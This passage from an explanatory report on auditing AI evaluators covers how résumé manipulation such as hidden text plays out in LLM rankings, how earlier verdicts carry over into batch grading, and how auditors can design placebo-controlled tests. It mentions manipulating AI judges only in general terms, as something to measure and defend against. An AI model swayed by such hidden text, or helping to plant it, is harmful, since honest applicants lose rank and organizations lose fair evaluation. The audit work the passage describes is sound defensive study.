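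|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | none | 0 | 4.5 |

The last column shows how much an applicant gains by manipulating rather than abstaining while the others still manipulate. This gain never shrinks as more applicants manipulate. Suppose the employer interviews the top three of ten applicants. Each has a 30 percent chance of an interview whether all ten manipulate or nobody does, but an applicant who abstains while the other nine manipulate has no chance. So if applicants gain less compared with a pool where nobody manipulates, that doesn't show they have less reason to manipulate.

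The arithmetic explains only part of the decline. If the evaluator in the example otherwise kept the original order, two-thirds of the manipulated résumés would still rise in rank when eight applicants manipulate. DeepSeek's share was close to zero, so DeepSeek may also have given less weight to text that most résumés contained. Testing this would require calculating the gain compared with abstaining, but Baxi and colleagues report only the gain compared with no manipulation.

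They also did not study the effect on applicants who don't manipulate, but the average loss can be calculated because ten ranks always add up to 55. When one résumé gained 4.2 places, the other nine lost almost half a place each on average. In the example, if k applicants manipulate, the others lose a total of k(10 − k)/2 places, which is highest when half the applicants manipulate.

For the same reason, comparing manipulated and unmanipulated résumés within one pool exaggerates the effect. In a ranking of two, a manipulation that always puts a résumé first improves its average rank by half a place, from 1.5 to 1. The other résumé drops half a place, so the two end up a full place apart. In Phillips' notation, δ is −1 and the measured gap is twice the direct effect.

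When there is instead a fixed pass mark and no limit on passes, one applicant's gain does not directly hurt the others, and the number of undeserved passes keeps growing as more people manipulate the evaluator.

### Carry-over from one verdict to the next

Submissions can affect each other even without a ranking. To save money, an organization may send many submissions to an AI evaluator in one conversation, so that the model reads its earlier verdicts before giving the next. Temkit tested this by having twelve models give yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier items, whose verdicts were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split.

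The earlier verdicts changed a model's most common answer in 15.3 percent of the combinations tested. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model's answers already varied between runs. These items are likely to include the close cases where a manipulation can also change the result.

The direction of the effect is less clear. Temkit describes an average shift of about 5 percentage points toward "no". But by the study's own definition of its scores, "no" became 11.3 points less common after mostly negative verdicts and 10.1 points less common after evenly split ones, while "yes" became 5.3 points more common after mostly positive ones. In a separate check of two models' answer probabilities, "yes" also became more likely after either mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts. Subtracting a fixed amount is therefore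 not a reliable way to correct for the shift. Mixing good and bad submissions isn't reliable either, since evenly split verdicts had nearly as much effect as mostly negative ones. The simplest solution is to start a new conversation for each submission.

Randomizing the order within a conversation helps only partly. Suppose that a manipulated version (M) and a placebo version (P) share a conversation, and that each comes first half the time. Let c_M be the change in the second verdict when the manipulated version came first, and c_P the change when the placebo came first. The measured effects are:

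- manipulated version first: M − (P + c_M)
- placebo first: (M + c_P) − P
- average: M − P + (c_P − c_M)/2

The carry-over cancels out only if it is the same after the manipulated version as after the placebo. If the manipulation makes the next verdict 4 points more favorable and the placebo has no such effect, the audit understates susceptibility by 2 points.

Other people's responses can also influence a verdict if the evaluator sees them. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, an AI model answered a question, read six invented responses and answered again. Judges then rated the final answer with and without seeing the six responses. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the visible responses were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's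 ratings barely changed.

The reason for these opposite reactions is uncertain, because the analysis recorded whether the responses were right but not whether they agreed with the answer being rated. Some judges may have followed the majority, while others may have rated an answer higher when it appeared beside worse ones.

### When to remove competition and when to measure it

If an organization's evaluator scores each submission separately, auditors should too, using a new conversation for every version with no other submissions visible. If the evaluator ranks submissions, auditors can alter one document per pool, run the same pool in the same order with placebo text in that document instead, and compare the document's two ranks. This measures what one person gains when nobody else manipulates. Small pools of résumés are currently close to that condition. If 1 percent of applicants use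 hidden text, the chance that at least one of nine rivals does is about 9 percent.

Some organizations need to keep competition in the audit because it is part of what they want to measure. An employer with ten interview slots or a conference that accepts a fixed number of papers needs to know what happens when many submitters manipulate their documents. Auditors can randomly assign pools to contain no manipulated documents, a few, or many, then compare the results of the unmanipulated documents across pools to measure how much honest submitters lose.

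Each pool then counts as one observation, because the ranks within it depend on each other. Baxi and colleagues ran 100 rounds for each test of a single manipulated résumé, but every round used the same job and résumés built from the same template, so the results provide little evidence about other jobs.

If an organization grades in batches, the audit should use batches of the same size and include some with no manipulated submissions. Auditors can then check whether an ordinary submission gets a different verdict when it follows a manipulated one.
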